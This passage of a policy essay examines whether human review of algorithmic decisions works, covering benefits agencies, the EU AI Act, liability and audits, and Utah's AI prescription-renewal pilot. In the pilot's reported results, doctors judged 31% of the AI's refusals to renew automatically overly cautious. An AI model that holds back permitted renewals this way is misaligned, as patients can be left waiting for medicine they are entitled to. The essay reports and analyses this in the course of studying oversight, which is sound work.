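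Still, Polish job centres and US insurers show that human oversight can fail as badly in practice as in any laboratory experiment. A law can easily require a reviewer, but it is much harder to require the time, independent information and managerial support that made oversight work in the good cases. The benefits of good design may also fade. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI wears down the skills overseers need.

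Lawmakers can fix some of these faults. Crootof and colleagues complained that the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act did not require the organisations using a system to train their overseers or give them authority. Article 26 of the final Act requires both.

On the third premise, governments also adopt bad systems without promising human review, as Michigan's unemployment agency did and Australia's government did with Robodebt. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong far more often when no person was involved. Courts can also recognize when a reviewer's role is only nominal. Austria's employment service defended its algorithm as a mere "second opinion", but the country's highest administrative court did not accept that the advisers' formal role settled the matter.

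But Green is right that involving a human reassures people whether or not it helps. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* cites a growing number of studies in which people are more comfortable with AI decisions when a person is involved, and warns that this can create unwarranted trust. That risk is a good reason to make agencies publish their reviewers' catch rates, but a weaker reason to remove the reviewers.

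Requiring a human reviewer also doesn't have to shift blame away from the agency, because the law can still make the agency pay for the harm. Green's better argument is that even perfect reviewers can't justify some systems. If police facial recognition is wrong because it expands surveillance, it would still be wrong if reviewers corrected every false match.

The argument from average accuracy also has a gap, because a system can beat people overall and still do badly on unusual cases. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a human driver who steers around a kangaroo at night despite never having seen one. This supports sending unusual cases to people, but not having people review everything.

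### Whether people have a right to a human decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues against a general right to a human decision, which some people think a person deserves even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. He considers four possible grounds for the right and finds that none justifies it: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and getting reasons, the need for individual consideration, and harm to others. He prefers an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, which would also address due process, privacy and discrimination. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* calls this a right to better decisions, whether a human or a machine makes them.

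Solove and Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023) that decisions about people involve special moral and emotional considerations, so human flaws alone are not enough to justify using a machine. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the dignity argument. In the strong version, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. In the weaker version, a human matters because they can consider individual circumstances or let someone challenge the result.

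If a machine read a claimant's evidence, gave accurate reasons and erred less often than officials, the claimant would have little to complain about under the weaker version, but the decision would still be wrong under the strong version. The strong version seems most convincing when a decision expresses blame, such as a criminal sentence or a finding of fraud. It is hard to see why someone whose housing benefit was approved correctly would need a human to have calculated it.

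The weaker version also supports requiring a person to hear the claimant, not just sign off on the decision. A clerk who confirms a refusal without meeting the claimant shows them no more respect than the software did. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) goes further and concludes that the right in Article 22 has neither ensured accuracy nor protected dignity. It argues that the law should support people's agency by other means as well, or instead.

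### What the alternatives prevent and cost

| Alternative | What it can prevent | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional oversight | An agency adopting a system that doesn't work or should not exist | Testing and delay before any benefit |
| Right to contest before a human | A wrong decision standing after someone disputes it | No help for people who don't ask |
| Strict liability for deployers | Organisations saving money by tolerating errors | Pays only for harm that someone discovers and proves |
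| Independent audit | Patterns that no single case reveals | Does not by itself correct past decisions |
| Banning a use | Harm that would persist even if the system were accurate | Loses any benefit of the system |
| Full automation with monitoring | Delay, and errors that reviewers add | Mistakes take effect before anyone finds them |

Green proposes institutional oversight, under which an agency that wants to use an algorithm would first publish a written case for it, with evidence that it is accurate, fair and open to inspection. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could largely decide alone. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In intermediate cases, people should decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm helps them. The agency would run these experiments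 first with members of the public and then with staff like its own.

The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Similarly, a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, requires city departments to publish a report and get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

Green's rule is the only option in the table that requires an agency to prove in advance that its reviewers are useful. But laboratory results may not predict what happens at work, and the best evidence for Colorado's child-welfare tool came from a trial on real cases. The rule would work better if it allowed a small randomised trial before full approval. A public vote is also weak protection for unpopular groups, such as people suspected of benefit fraud.

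A right to contest lets people affected by a decision supply facts that the system never had. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right modelled on due process, alongside rules for the system as a whole. Green objects that this puts the burden on people who have already suffered harm, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use the right. The objection is serious because few US patients appeal insurance denials.

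Strict liability would make a deployer pay for a wrong decision even if it had been careful. The deployer could then choose the cheapest way to prevent errors, whether that was better software, more reviewers or no automation. *Humans Outside the Loop* also proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, and notes that contracts often protect the companies that make AI products.

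The EU has not gone this far. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025. New product liability rules apply from 9 December 2026 and cover software makers, but they exclude purely financial losses, such as a refused benefit.

Audits are good at finding patterns. New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of some hiring software. The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. But equal selection rates don't show that the software picks good candidates, and an audit may change nothing unless someone is required to act on the results.

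When the use itself is the problem, only a ban is sure to fix it. But even a ban can depend on whether there is a human in the loop. The AI Act prohibits predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling, but permits tools that support a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime. Police who want to keep a tool therefore have a reason to describe it as supporting a human assessment.

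### Utah's prescription renewals

Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* for laws that take people out of the loop, citing evidence that automation works well in fields such as healthcare and transport. The UK already allows many significant decisions without individual review, Canada does so for lower-impact federal decisions, and Utah is trying a riskier approach.

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions. The system may not issue new prescriptions or renew controlled drugs. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to the contract (Mello, 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*).

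Doctors review every request in the first phase. The company will then check 10% of cases, and later a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months:

| AI's recommendation | Share of requests | What doctors thought |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | The first doctor agreed in 91% of cases, and the first or second in 97% |
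| Don't renew automatically | 28% | 69% agreed, and 31% called it overly cautious |

The 97% agreement rate is biased upward. A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information, which could only raise the rate. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and were reviewing what the AI had already recommended, though the state has started an independent review.

These results are for an AI with a doctor in the loop. Fierce Healthcare reported in August that the pilot was still in its first phase, so it had not yet shown what happens without a doctor checking. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to misuse the system.

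The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. That was true, but it is the kind of reassurance Green warns about, because the pilot aims to stop having a physician review each one. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that none of the five people on the board overseeing the programme is a doctor.

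Public Citizen (2026), a US consumer group, objects that human review will become occasional instead of continuous. If 3% of renewals are inappropriate, 1,000 renewals would include 30 bad ones, and checking 10% of the renewals would cover about three of them. That may be enough to notice that the system is getting worse, but it would not protect the other 27 patients. Patients can also be harmed if they run out of medicine while waiting for a doctor. A fair test would compare both risks with what happens under ordinary care.

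### A benefits agency chooses

Suppose a benefits agency's software proposes 10,000 refusals a year and gets 200 of them wrong. Of these errors, 100 are among the 500 people with irregular earnings, and the other 100 are among the remaining 9,500 people. Caseworkers spend 30 minutes on each refusal they review. They correct 60% of the wrong ones and wrongly grant 3% of the claims that the software was right to refuse.

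The agency could also offer a two-hour hearing on request. Suppose 30% of wrongly refused claimants and 10% of correctly refused claimants ask for one. Suppose also that hearings reverse 80% of the wrong refusals they review and 3% of the correct ones. These figures are invented, but the agency has to weigh rates like these.

| Arrangement | Staff hours | Wrong refusals left | Claims wrongly granted |
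|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic refusal, no review | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Caseworker reviews every refusal | 5,000 | 80 | 294 |
| Hearing on request only | 2,080 | 152 | 29 |
| Caseworker reviews irregular earners only | 250 | 140 | 12 |
| Review of irregular earners, plus hearing on request | 2,290 | 106 | 41 |

Reviewing every refusal leaves the fewest people wrongly refused, but it raises total errors from 200 to 374 and takes the most staff time, more than twice as much as the last arrangement. In this example, it does less harm than that arrangement only if a wrong refusal is at least about ten times as bad as a wrong grant. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a system for allocating humanitarian aid, takes this approach, stating that the system "may not reject anyone on its own". The rule makes sense if a mistake could leave someone without food.

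For many benefits the last arrangement looks better, but the agency can choose it only if it knows that the software does badly on irregular earners. Green's pre-use justification should reveal this, provided the agency tests each group separately. It should also reveal an unlawful formula like Robodebt's, which none of the arrangements in the table would fix. Once the system is running, an audit of 300 random refusals would find about six errors on average. Perhaps three would involve irregular earners, which would be enough to justify a closer look at that group.

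Liability would add some pressure on the agency. If it owed €2,000 for each wrong refusal, the 106 that remain could cost it €212,000. It would pay far less if only a few of those claimants learned of the mistake, so it should have to tell people when an audit finds that it wrongly refused them.

An EU agency could probably adopt this arrangement, but only if national law authorised the automatic refusals, as Article 22 requires. Benefits eligibility is also a high-risk use under the AI Act, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires a human who can override the system, not one who is present for every decision.

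The agency should also keep the software out of the hearings. Nevada planned to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence, with a human referee to review and sign each one. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), the aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. A referee with five minutes can read the draft but probably not the transcript, so a claimant who asked for a human hearing would in effect get a second automated decision.
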